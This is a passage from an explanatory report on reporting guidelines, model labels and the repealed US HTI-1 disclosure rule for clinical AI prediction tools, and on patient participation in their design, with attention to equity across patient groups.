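Another item covers patient and public involvement, which researchers should describe, or state that there was none. Collins and colleagues surveyed 200 people on a draft, and 69% favoured including the item, just short of the 70% needed. Only three respondents listed patient representation or engagement as a field of work. The steering group still kept the item for discussion, and it stayed on the list after the final meeting.

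TRIPOD+AI was not designed for generative tools. According to *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026), existing guidelines fall short because a language model can give different answers to the same question and may have been trained on so much text that nobody can be sure the test questions were new to it. Reviewers used TRIPOD-LLM, the version for language models, in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* to check, among other things, whether studies had addressed fairness, bias and the setting in which clinicians would use the model.

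### Reporting a result and achieving one

None of these items requires a model to perform well for any group. If a model misses 10% of cancers in men and 40% in women, researchers meet the subgroup item in full by publishing both figures with confidence intervals. A team whose model works equally well for both sexes does not meet the item if it publishes only a combined figure. Researchers can also meet the fairness item by stating that they did nothing about fairness.

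Collins and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI is not meant to prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, or to appraise quality. For appraisal, they recommend a separate tool, PROBAST. Alderman and colleagues ask developers to report any fairness methods they use, including whether they set different thresholds for different groups, but do not endorse these methods because researchers still dispute their validity.

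One reason to keep the two duties separate is that a duty to achieve equal results would require someone to decide which results must be equal, since calibration and error rates can rarely both be equal across groups. The wrong choice could leave every group worse off, as in the statin study. Another reason is that researchers may be more willing to publish a gap if doing so does not count as a failure.

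A drawback of TRIPOD+AI is that it leaves researchers a lot of choice in what to report. It asks them to specify their performance measures and gives calibration as an example, but its subgroup item does not name a measure. A team can therefore report how well its model ranks patients within each group and omit calibration by group, even though a clinician applying a threshold needs calibration more.

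### From accuracy studies to trials

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test, such as an AI reading of a scan, with the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition, such as a biopsy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out what to report when the test uses AI. Of its 40 items, 14 are new for AI and four are revised from older ones, according to the checklist in *AUDIT-AI*. STARD-AI encourages researchers to describe their datasets and consider algorithmic bias and fairness. Several of these guidelines share authors. For example, Gary Collins, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston all worked on both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, so similar equity items in the two are not independent support for including them.

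DECIDE-AI covers the first, small-scale use of a tool with patients. Besides safety, it covers how staff work with the tool (human factors). Human factors matter for equity because staff can follow a score more readily for one group than for another, even when it is equally accurate for both.

If the tool goes on to a clinical trial, investigators use SPIRIT-AI to write the plan and CONSORT-AI to report the results. CONSORT-AI adds 11 items on AI to the standard checklist for trials, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. A published plan is useful for equity because investigators who promise to compare groups can't quietly drop the comparison later. Unlike a report on a model's accuracy, a randomized trial can also show whether patients do better with the tool than without it. But a trial just large enough to detect an overall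 benefit will usually be too small to detect a difference in benefit between groups.

### Labels for buyers and users

Clinicians often use a model without having read the study behind it. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a one-page label called Model Facts, based on the product information for food, drugs and devices. Computer scientists outside healthcare had already begun using similar summaries, called model cards, and the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, has since produced one for healthcare.

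The idea came from a question about a model that predicted which patients would die during a hospital stay. The developers meant it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative treatment, but during planning somebody asked whether staff could also use it to decide who should go to intensive care. This reminded the team of a pneumonia model that Microsoft researchers had described in 2015. That model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used it to decide who needed less treatment might have withheld the care that was keeping those patients alive. Good calibration would not have prevented this, since the model correctly reflected how patients with asthma fared under the treatment they were getting.

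The Model Facts label has sections on uses and warnings, as well as on how the model calculates its score and how well it performs. TRIPOD+AI has no item specifically on uses to avoid. The first Model Facts label was for Sepsis Watch, a model at Duke University's hospitals that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the label, staff should use the model only in settings where the team has evaluated it. They should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically.

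Some of these limits reflect which patients were in the data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes a model designed for adults who arrive through the emergency department. The developers did not train it to detect sepsis in intensive care, and they left out patients admitted directly to surgery.

The original label had no section on fairness, although Sendak and colleagues thought clinicians might need to know the demographic make-up of the training and test data. The label's most useful feature for equity may be that a hospital adopting the model has to produce a new version with performance figures for its own patients. Researchers have retested Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments of a community health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

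*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested another sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals use. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Random guessing would score 0.5. A buyer who saw only an average would not know which end of the range to expect.

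### A completed checklist

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) included a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist with *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*. They took five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant and turned them into nomograms, charts on which a clinician adds up points for a patient's characteristics and reads off a risk. Their data came from 50,356 adults who had transplants in the United States between 2000 and 2022, and they tested the nomograms on the 9,255 most recent patients.

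Suppose an American transplant centre where half the patients are Hispanic is considering the nomogram derived from a neural network. The checklist is an index to the paper, so the centre has to look up most of the answers there. The table covers the checklist lines that matter most to the centre.

| What TRIPOD+AI asks for | What Pigot and colleagues provide | What the centre can learn |
|---|---|---|
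| Known health inequalities | "None" | Nothing about whether some groups are less likely to get a heart or to survive |
| Source and representativeness of the data | A national registry, with a list of exclusions | The data are national, but cover only people who received a transplant |
| Number and location of hospitals | The registry's name, but no number of hospitals | Not whether centres like this one contributed many patients |
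| Outcome, and whether its assessment was consistent across groups | Death within 365 days, with no comparison of groups | The outcome is objective, but follow-up may have been more complete for some groups |
| Variation in performance between hospitals | "N/A" | Nothing about how much results differ from one hospital to another |
| Approaches to fairness | A reference to an exploratory analysis of subgroups | The team looked for gaps but describes no attempt to close them |
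| Patient and public involvement | "None" | No sign that patients influenced the work |
| Characteristics of the patients | A table that includes sex and race or ethnicity | Hispanic patients made up 7.7% of the training data and 10.5% of the test data |
| The full model | Free code and an interactive version online | The centre can try the nomogram on its own records |
| Performance by subgroup | AUROC by sex and by race or ethnicity | The nomogram ranks Hispanic and Black patients less well than White patients |
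| Handling of missing or poor-quality inputs | "None" | No instructions for a patient whose blood test is missing |

The subgroup results are the most informative. The nomogram's AUROC was 0.66 for White patients, 0.62 for Hispanic patients and about 0.62 for Black patients, so it does not rank patients very well in any group. Switching to another model from the study would not remove the gap, because every model ranked Black and Hispanic patients less well. Pigot and colleagues infer that the cause lies in the predictors and the patients studied rather than in any modelling step. Death rates were nearly the same in the three groups, so they can't explain the gap.

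However, the figure for Hispanic patients is imprecise because only 87 of them died. A comparison model with the same AUROC in this group had a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.68.

The centre would learn less about calibration. The nomogram overestimated risk overall, predicting a death rate of about 11% when the actual rate was 9.3%. Statistical tests found no difference in the nomograms' calibration between groups, but with so few deaths the tests could easily miss a difference, and the paper does not tabulate calibration for each group. If the centre's doctors planned to act when predicted risk reached a particular level, they would not know how much to trust the score for half their patients.

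They could check it themselves, since the nomogram is public, but small numbers would again be a problem. A centre that performs 40 transplants a year, with a death rate of 9%, would need almost 28 years to record 100 deaths, so it would probably have to pool its records with those of similar centres.

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Pigot and colleagues are reporting research rather than selling a product, and they say the nomograms need testing in practice before hospitals adopt them. Writing "None" is also more helpful than hiding an omission. But the example shows that a team can complete every line of a checklist without giving a particular hospital the information it needs.

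### How disclosure could improve equity

Disclosure makes patients better off only if five steps succeed in turn. Someone has to measure a gap between groups, then disclose it. A person who buys, uses or regulates the model has to read and understand the disclosure. Someone then has to act on it, and the action has to help patients. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

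Measurement can fail when a dataset does not record group membership or contains too few people from a group. Pigot and colleagues combined Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients into an "other" category, but the combined category still included only 54 deaths, too few to support any finding.

Sendak and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that making information public is easy, but ensuring that the people who need it can find, understand and assess it is hard. AUROC, for example, may help a statistician compare two models, but it gives no guidance to a nurse who has just received an alert about a patient.

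Readers who understand the problem also need a useful way to respond. A developer can collect more data or choose a better outcome to predict, while a hospital can recalibrate the score, restrict its use or refuse to buy it. Not all of these responses help the affected group. If a hospital learns that a model is unreliable for Hispanic patients and stops using it for them, they are protected from bad predictions but may be left without a tool that benefits everyone else. They gain only if clinicians' unaided judgement is better than the model, or if the hospital finds them something better.

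The strongest reason to doubt that disclosure alone will achieve much is that the people with the most at stake often have the least power to act. Patients rarely choose which risk score their hospital uses and may not know it uses one. Collins and colleagues suggest that editors and funders could require researchers to follow the TRIPOD+AI guideline, and that healthcare professionals could check that enough is known about a model before they buy or use it. For patients and the public, they suggest advocating that others use the guideline.

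Since January 2025, American rules have required vendors of medical record software to disclose 31 facts about the AI products they distribute. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* adds fields to cover them. A small hospital that can see these facts may still have no statistician to recalibrate the model in its record software and no practical alternative to it.

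But disclosure can sometimes work without an active reader. A developer who expects to publish results for each group has a reason to find and fix problems before then. Publishing a problem can also bring it to the attention of someone with the power to make changes. Alderman and colleagues point out that once Obermeyer's team had shown the racial bias in the care management model, the model could be reformulated to reduce it. Outside researchers discovered that bias, which suggests that giving independent teams access to models and data may matter as much as developers' own documentation.

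Duke tries to connect its labels to people who can act on them. Sendak and colleagues recommend that a governance body approve each model and its label, much as hospital committees oversee the use of drugs. For Sepsis Watch, *Accelerating health system innovation* describes a committee of administrative, medical and nursing leaders that monitors the programme. Front-line staff can submit comments, and some helped design the evaluation that would inform the decision on whether to keep the tool. This gives clinicians a way to get a decision in response to a warning, but patients still depend on the committee to act for them.

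## Whether model documentation is complete, read and acted on

Committees such as Duke's depend on documents that vendors and researchers write, and those documents have often left out much of what a buyer needs. Epic, a major American supplier of hospital record software, gives customers a written summary of each prediction model it offers. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines* (Lu et al., 2022) compared the documents for 12 of these models with 15 reporting guidelines. The guidelines together contained 220 different items, and the median completion rate for applicable items was 39%. This is a rough measure, because no short summary could cover 220 items and some items matter far more than others.

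Research papers had similar gaps. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 papers against the 2015 version of TRIPOD. The median paper reported 38.7% of the items, and only about 6% of papers reported the model's predictive performance in full. The papers came out in 2018 and 2019, before the newer TRIPOD+AI checklist, so the audit gives a baseline but can't show whether that checklist has helped.

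The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI tools that count as medical devices and publishes a summary for most of those it authorises. For *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues read the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and fewer than a fifth gave their ages. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries for 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale of disclosure. The average score was 3.3, and scores had risen by less than one point since the FDA issued guidance in 2021. Manufacturers may have told the FDA more than it published, but a hospital checking whether a device works for its Black patients has only the published summary and whatever the manufacturer agrees to add.

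In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the commercial decision tools they used. The California Department of Justice (2026) later told federal regulators that many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors built their models because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking how this affected bias.

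A document can also be complete but wrong. The department pointed to a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over what it described as false claims to healthcare providers. Audits of completeness would not catch false claims, since they check only whether a document covers a topic. Checking whether a statement is true usually takes access to the model and to patient records.

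### Warnings at the bedside

Even a complete and accurate document has no effect if its readers don't change what they do. A randomised experiment from 2023 gives some reason to worry about this, although it tested explanations rather than documentation. An explanation covers a single prediction, for example by showing which parts of a patient's X-ray led the model to suspect pneumonia, while documentation describes the model as a whole.

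In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased predictions, such as a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray, which for the biased predictions highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Even with these heat maps, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

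The experiment suggests that clinicians will often follow a faulty model even with evidence of the fault in front of them, and these clinicians were working without the distractions of a busy ward. It doesn't show that labels fail, because a heat map is a much less direct warning than a sentence stating that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80. A label is probably more likely to help if somebody reads it before the hospital starts using the model.

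### The American disclosure rule

The United States has tried making such information compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey that ONC cited in the Federal Register, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having certified software.

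In January 2024 ONC issued a rule, HTI-1, that extended certification to predictive tools. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide information the rule calls source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that some of these were already compulsory for simpler decision aids, including who developed the tool, who paid for it, what published evidence supports it, and when the developer released or revised it. The new ones included the tool's purpose, its out-of-scope uses, the data used for training and testing, and whether the tool uses demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances. The full set of 31 also covered known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's repeal.

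HTI-1 required the software to give users a plain-language description of a predictive tool, either on the screen or through a click or a link. A nurse could therefore use a tool every day without seeing its description. The software also had to let users record and change a tool's attributes, so a hospital could in principle add results from its own patients. HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied as part of their product.

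ONC meant the attributes for organisations as well as individual clinicians. According to *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, by the health information association AHIMA, they were supposed to help organisations judge whether a predictive tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC expected hospitals with this information to choose more accurate tools, and it estimated the savings for two examples. For sepsis, it predicted that better detection would save up to $3 billion over ten years. ONC made this forecast before any hospital had seen a label, and assumed that hospitals would use the information to choose better tools and that those tools would improve care.

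### ONC's case for repeal

On 29 December 2025, almost exactly a year after the developers' deadline, ONC proposed to abolish the disclosure and risk management requirements. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would remove every source attribute, including the older ones for simpler decision aids.

Politics played a part in ONC's move to change the rule. ONC had cited two executive orders when it issued HTI-1, one on racial equity and one on AI safety. The new administration revoked both in January 2025 and, in a further order, directed agencies to review their actions under the AI safety order. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the disclosures more than six months before the AI safety order was issued, but said the two had much the same aims. The California Department of Justice replied that an agency can't justify changing a rule simply by citing an executive order.

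ONC also gave practical reasons. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes. It knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed one, and of no case in which the disclosures had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that hospitals and clinicians did not find the information valuable after all, and that the savings it had forecast were not appearing.

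Developers had also complained that the requirements were costly, held back innovation and applied only to certified record software, while other technology companies could sell similar tools without disclosing anything. ONC accepted the complaint and said it lacked the authority to treat similar products alike.

The argument about uneven treatment has some merit, because a hospital that bought a sepsis model from a separate company might get no label. But it could equally support extending the requirement, if Congress gave an agency the power to do so. California answered that ONC's standards influence the whole market because almost every hospital uses certified software, so ONC should not lower them to match the least regulated competitors.

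The claim about use has limited support. ONC's evidence on clinicians' time and training came from a letter by the trade association of the companies that had to comply. These companies know their users and may well be right, but they also had an interest in the outcome. They could presumably have counted how often anyone opened a label in their software, but ONC cited no such count.

Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC did cite usage data. It quoted results from real-world tests that developers publish to show that hospitals relied on a function for combining records from different sources. Epic's customers, for example, had used the function to reconcile 66 million medications. Those results were for 2024, before source attributes reached users, so the earliest comparable figures for labels would have been for 2025, and ONC made its proposal before that year ended.

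Some of the evidence ONC was looking for would also be hard to find in public. If a hospital committee reads that a developer never tested a model on children and decides not to buy it, nobody has a reason to publish the decision. The lack of public evidence after one year could mean that nobody reads the labels, or that a small number of committees read them carefully. A small number may be enough, since one purchasing decision can affect every patient in a hospital.

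### The reply from buyers and states

Most people who commented on this part of the proposal opposed it. Nonalgorithmic reports that some argued that the real readers of a label are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, so judging it by its use at the bedside is wrong. This fits the purpose AHIMA described and the way Duke approves its labels.

The California Department of Justice offered the most detailed evidence of demand for model documentation. Providers told its investigators that understandable, comprehensive information from vendors was important. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, the industry group behind one of the model cards. Of more than 150 members who responded in March 2025, about 90% rated transparency as important. Support was especially strong for disclosing a model's limitations and risks and for testing it for bias. The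 coalition had also introduced its model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial.

None of this shows that anyone used a label to make a decision. Almost everyone says in surveys that transparency is important, and members of a group that promotes model cards are especially likely to. Some of the respondents worked for technology companies, not hospitals. The 36 health systems are better evidence, because adopting a card takes some effort, but that count doesn't show whether any of them rejected or repaired a model because of the card.

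California's findings about hospitals are more useful as evidence that disclosure is needed. If hospitals depend on vendors' assurances because they can't see how a model works, a disclosure rule addresses that problem. The department conceded that some providers might struggle to evaluate a product from its card, but argued that ONC should then improve the card. It also warned that repeal would shift work to hospitals, which have a federal duty to look for discrimination in the decision tools they use.

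Both sides can be right about who reads the label, because its 31 attributes mixed facts a clinician might need during a shift, such as which patients the tool is not for, with facts only a specialist would use, such as how the developer validated the model. A regulator could have kept a short warning for clinicians and sent the rest to the hospital's purchasing team. That would have answered much of the complaint about screens nobody reads.

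### The final rule

ONC released its final rule on 26 October 2026 and went ahead with the repeal. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of their predictive tools under the certification programme, or keep their attributes and risk practices under review. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the burden discouraged investment. ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

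The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* from GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC had proposed that the decision support changes start on the rule's main effective date. Nonalgorithmic also gives 28 December as the end date for the disclosure and risk management requirements, which will have lasted just under two years.

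ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues in its introduction that developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that lower barriers will bring in competitors and give hospitals more choice. The government expects savings of $108.1 million a year, which it values at $1.55 billion in total. These savings are for the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, including the one on decision support, so they don't show what model labels cost.

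The 34 criteria that ONC originally proposed to remove also included all 13 on privacy and security, but it kept those 13 after most commenters objected. Healthcare providers had warned that developers might drop privacy and security features to save money and leave hospitals to check for them. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) explains that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

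The same argument applies to model labels, since a rural hospital with little bargaining power over encryption has no more over training data. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, defends treating security and labels differently by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice to be left to the market. This seems wrong about the content of the labels. Whether a developer tested a model on Hispanic patients is a fact about the product, and a hospital can't discover it by looking at the software. ONC's better argument for the distinction is that it had seen no benefit from the labels to weigh against their cost.

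### What hospitals have in place of the rule

From 28 December a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require these facts in purchase contracts and again with every model update. It also advises them to do their own monitoring, since no federal rule will require developers to monitor a predictive tool's performance after launch. A large academic hospital can probably do all of this. A small one may have no lawyer to negotiate the clause, and if it serves a poorer or more rural population, the loss of information will affect patients who already have worse access to care.

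Vendors may keep the labels they have already built. In its proposal, ONC predicted that developers would not remove several other functions just because certification no longer required them, since removal costs money and annoys customers. That prediction is less reassuring for labels, because a vendor could keep a label on screen without updating it when the model changes. The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade body, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments in general terms and said it was still evaluating the rule, but has not indicated what its members will do.

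FDA review fills only part of the gap. *Nonalgorithmic* notes that many of the decision support tools in health record software fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. For the tools it does review, the audits above suggest that hospitals will often find little in the published summary about the patients each tool was tested on.

A hospital may learn more from its own records than from a vendor's label. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from health insurance, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not approved. A description of the training data would not have revealed this, because finding it required comparing the AI's decisions with the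 reviewers' decisions. The public learned of it only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records. The published figures are not broken down by patient group, so they can't show whether the AI approved requests less often for some groups, but a hospital that kept similar records could check.

### Whether documentation has changed disparities

No study appears to connect the documentation of clinical models to a change in health disparities. ONC said it had found no published research showing that source attributes improved how hospitals evaluate and use AI, which is an earlier step. In response, the California Department of Justice, which had good reason to cite such research, instead cited evidence of bias in algorithms and of demand for information.

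A government that imposes costs on developers should be able to say what patients get in return, and so far nobody can. This weakens the case for compulsory labels. ONC's forecast of $3 billion in savings does not show a benefit, because it relied on the assumption that needed testing.

But the lack of a study is poor evidence that labels have no effect, since almost any effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a model that leads them to treat 40% of sick patients in one group and 30% in another. If a label discloses this gap and 50 hospitals close it, the average gap across all the hospitals falls from 10 percentage points to 9.5. That change would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation in national figures, although it matters a great deal to patients at those 50 hospitals.

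ONC made the effect of labels even harder to measure by setting the same deadline for all certified developers, which left no obvious group of similar hospitals without labels for comparison. Repeal will create such a group, since only some hospitals will insist on labels in their contracts. But those hospitals are likely to be richer and better at managing AI in other ways, which would make labels look more effective than they are.

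An experiment with purchasing committees would be easier to interpret. Researchers could offer many committees the same set of sepsis models, give half of the committees the results for each patient group, and compare which models the two halves chose and what conditions they attached. This would show whether the committees, which commenters call the real readers of model documentation, read it and change their decisions as a result, though it would not measure effects on patients' health.

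There is better evidence that measuring a model's performance and publishing the result can lead to change. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The news site STAT reported the following year that Epic had overhauled the model. The updated sepsis model that researchers tested at four health systems in 2026 appears to be its successor. The updated model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the original at Michigan. The studies differ in their patients and methods, so some of the difference may not be due to improvement in the model.

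As with the care management model, outsiders found the fault, and their finding was serious and public enough to give the developer a reason to respond. A change by the developer can also reach every hospital that uses the model, including those with no committee to read a label. Documentation can support such scrutiny by showing researchers what the developer claims and which groups the developer did not test. However, the sepsis case concerned overall accuracy, and improving a model for everyone does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

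Even a perfect label would not prevent some harms. The California Department of Justice describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. The university found that this led to more double-booking of poorer and marginalised patients. A label could have accurately stated the model's purpose, its inputs and its accuracy in each group, but the harm came from how the clinics used the predictions. When a patient who had struggled to get there did turn up, someone else had the same appointment. The clinics could have offered these patients a lift or a reminder call instead, and the patients were well placed to say which would have helped.

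## How patients and communities take part in design, and what that has changed

Asking those patients which they needed would have been a simple form of participatory design. Joining a trial does not count as participation in this sense. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, distinguishes trial participants from patients who help design, run or interpret the research.

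In 2023 an American expert panel made engaging patients and communities one of its five principles for preventing racial and ethnic bias in healthcare algorithms (Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues, 2023, *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*). Four federal bodies, including ONC, had recruited the panel's nine members after an inquiry from Congress. Under the other four principles, developers and health systems should promote equity, make algorithms transparent and explainable, be open about fairness trade-offs, and accept accountability for the results. The panel also wanted regulators to require model cards or similar labels. It relied heavily on its own judgement and the comments it heard, because it found the published research limited.

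### The decisions open to participants

Participants can influence a project before any model exists by questioning which problem it should solve. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* reports more than 900 published models for breast cancer decisions, so another one may not be what patients need most. Participants can also say which outcome should be used to measure need. Patients might have warned the developers of the care management model against using costs.

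The next decision is what data to collect. Electronic records often omit things that nurses notice at the bedside, such as small changes in a patient's behaviour. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, warn that a system built on those records may have the same gaps.

Chin and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as partly ethical. Developers can calculate the consequences of each threshold, but they have no special authority on which is best.

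Staff know best how they will act on a score and whether they will have time to. General practitioners reported that CanRisk, a tool that predicts breast and ovarian cancer risk, took longer to complete than a typical appointment. *From bedside to bench* suggests that involving practitioners earlier might have prevented this.

Participants may also conclude that a hospital should not use a model at all, or should let patients refuse it. Chin and colleagues want patients to know when an algorithm is part of their care, how well it works for their demographic group and what the alternatives are. Many patients lack this information. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, quote a researcher who interviewed women about a clinical calculator. Most of the women did not know that it used race or ethnicity until the researcher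 went through it with them.

After launch, participants can suggest what to monitor besides accuracy. In San Francisco, patients might have asked the clinics to count how often a patient arrived to find someone else in their slot.

### Consultation, shared decisions and control

Participants' influence depends on what happens when they disagree with the developers. In a consultation, the developers listen and then decide. In a shared decision, the developers need the participants' agreement or give them votes. Under participant control, a patient or community organisation can change the plan or stop it.

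*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* describes a trial of ways to tell surgical patients about AI. Three advisers with relevant personal experience reviewed the material for patients and helped remove technical and promotional wording. The researchers are unusually frank about the limits of this role. They call it consultation because the advisers had no authority over the trial's design, outcomes or analysis.

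Participants can have more power over some parts of a project than others. *Dynamic prediction of cardiovascular risk from linked primary care records* is the plan for an Australian heart-risk model. Consumers sit on the project's steering committee and a reference group, which help set research priorities and oversee data use, but they had no direct part in choosing the modelling methods.

*Co-Producing AI* (2025) argues for giving communities more control, including vetoes at several points in a system's life. Some projects already claim a similar degree of community control. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects in healthcare and other fields, and classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. These proportions probably overstate how common community-led projects are, since a community that runs its own project has more reason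 to publicise it than a company that only held a few focus groups.

### Four methods

An advisory board is a group of patients or members of the public who meet regularly throughout a project. Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence*, recommend using the meetings to explain how models work, starting with a simple model in which each factor adds to or subtracts from the result, and moving on to complex ones later. According to *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, patient involvement in a project on severe mental illness redirected the research towards models whose predictions can be explained. A board can follow a project for years, but it is small, and its members may come to think like the researchers.

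A citizens' jury suits policy questions. Organisers recruit perhaps 12 to 25 people who roughly reflect the population, and expert witnesses with different views brief them. The jurors question the witnesses, deliberate for several days and vote or write recommendations. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues describe two British juries of 18 people each. The jurors valued accuracy over explanations for medical uses, but outside medicine they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

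In a co-design workshop, designers and future users work on the tool together. They typically discuss a real case, sketch or rearrange a mock-up of the screen, try it out and note where it fails. The designers then revise the mock-up, and the group meets again. In one project that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, the researchers walked physicians and nurses through the tool separately, so that the hospital hierarchy would be less likely to influence what they said. Workshops are good for finding problems with screens and routines, but participants rarely get to influence the model itself.

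Preference elicitation uses interviews, surveys or online exercises to convert people's values into numbers that a model or decision rule can use. It is the most direct way for patients to influence a threshold.

### From preferences to a threshold

A health system that plans to offer a preventive drug can ask people questions that help set the risk threshold for treatment. An interviewer describes the disease, the drug and its side effects, then asks a participant to imagine a group of people who all have the same risk. Only one of them needs the drug, and nobody can tell who. The interviewer asks how many unnecessary treatments the participant would accept to reach that person. Someone who would accept 19 is willing to treat 20 people when only one needs the drug, which implies a threshold of 5%. Accepting 9 implies a threshold of 1 in 10, or 10%. The answers give the ratio of harm to benefit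 that determines the optimal threshold.

Suppose a calibrated model scores 1,000 patients and gives 100 of them a risk of 20%, 300 a risk of 7% and 600 a risk of 2%.

| | 10% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 | 400 |
| Treated patients who need the drug | 20 | 41 |
| Treated patients who do not | 80 | 359 |

The two thresholds differ only in whether they include the 300 patients with a 7% risk. Treating these patients would give the drug to 21 more people who need it and 279 who do not, or about 13 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This should seem worthwhile to people who would accept 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, but not to those who would accept only 9.

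The interviewer has to word the question carefully, because a participant who thinks it is about the whole programme could answer "nine" and still be happy with a 5% threshold. Among all 400 patients treated at that threshold, there are fewer than nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Communities may give different answers. If the typical answer is 19 in one community and 9 in another, a single threshold will be wrong for at least one of them. Separate thresholds would match each community's typical answer, but two people with the same risk would get different offers because of where they live or who they are, and many people would still disagree with their own community's answer. When there is enough of the drug for everyone, it seems better to let individuals decide. Clinicians could recommend it to patients whose risk is 10% or higher and discuss it with each patient whose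 risk is between 5% and 10%. The American statin guideline similarly provides for a discussion just below its firm threshold.

The health system should also find out why the answers differ. If people in one community accept fewer unnecessary treatments because every clinic visit costs them a day's pay, setting a higher threshold for them would give them less care because they earn less. Paying for their time, or bringing the clinic to them, might change their answer.

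### Public rankings and the American lung score

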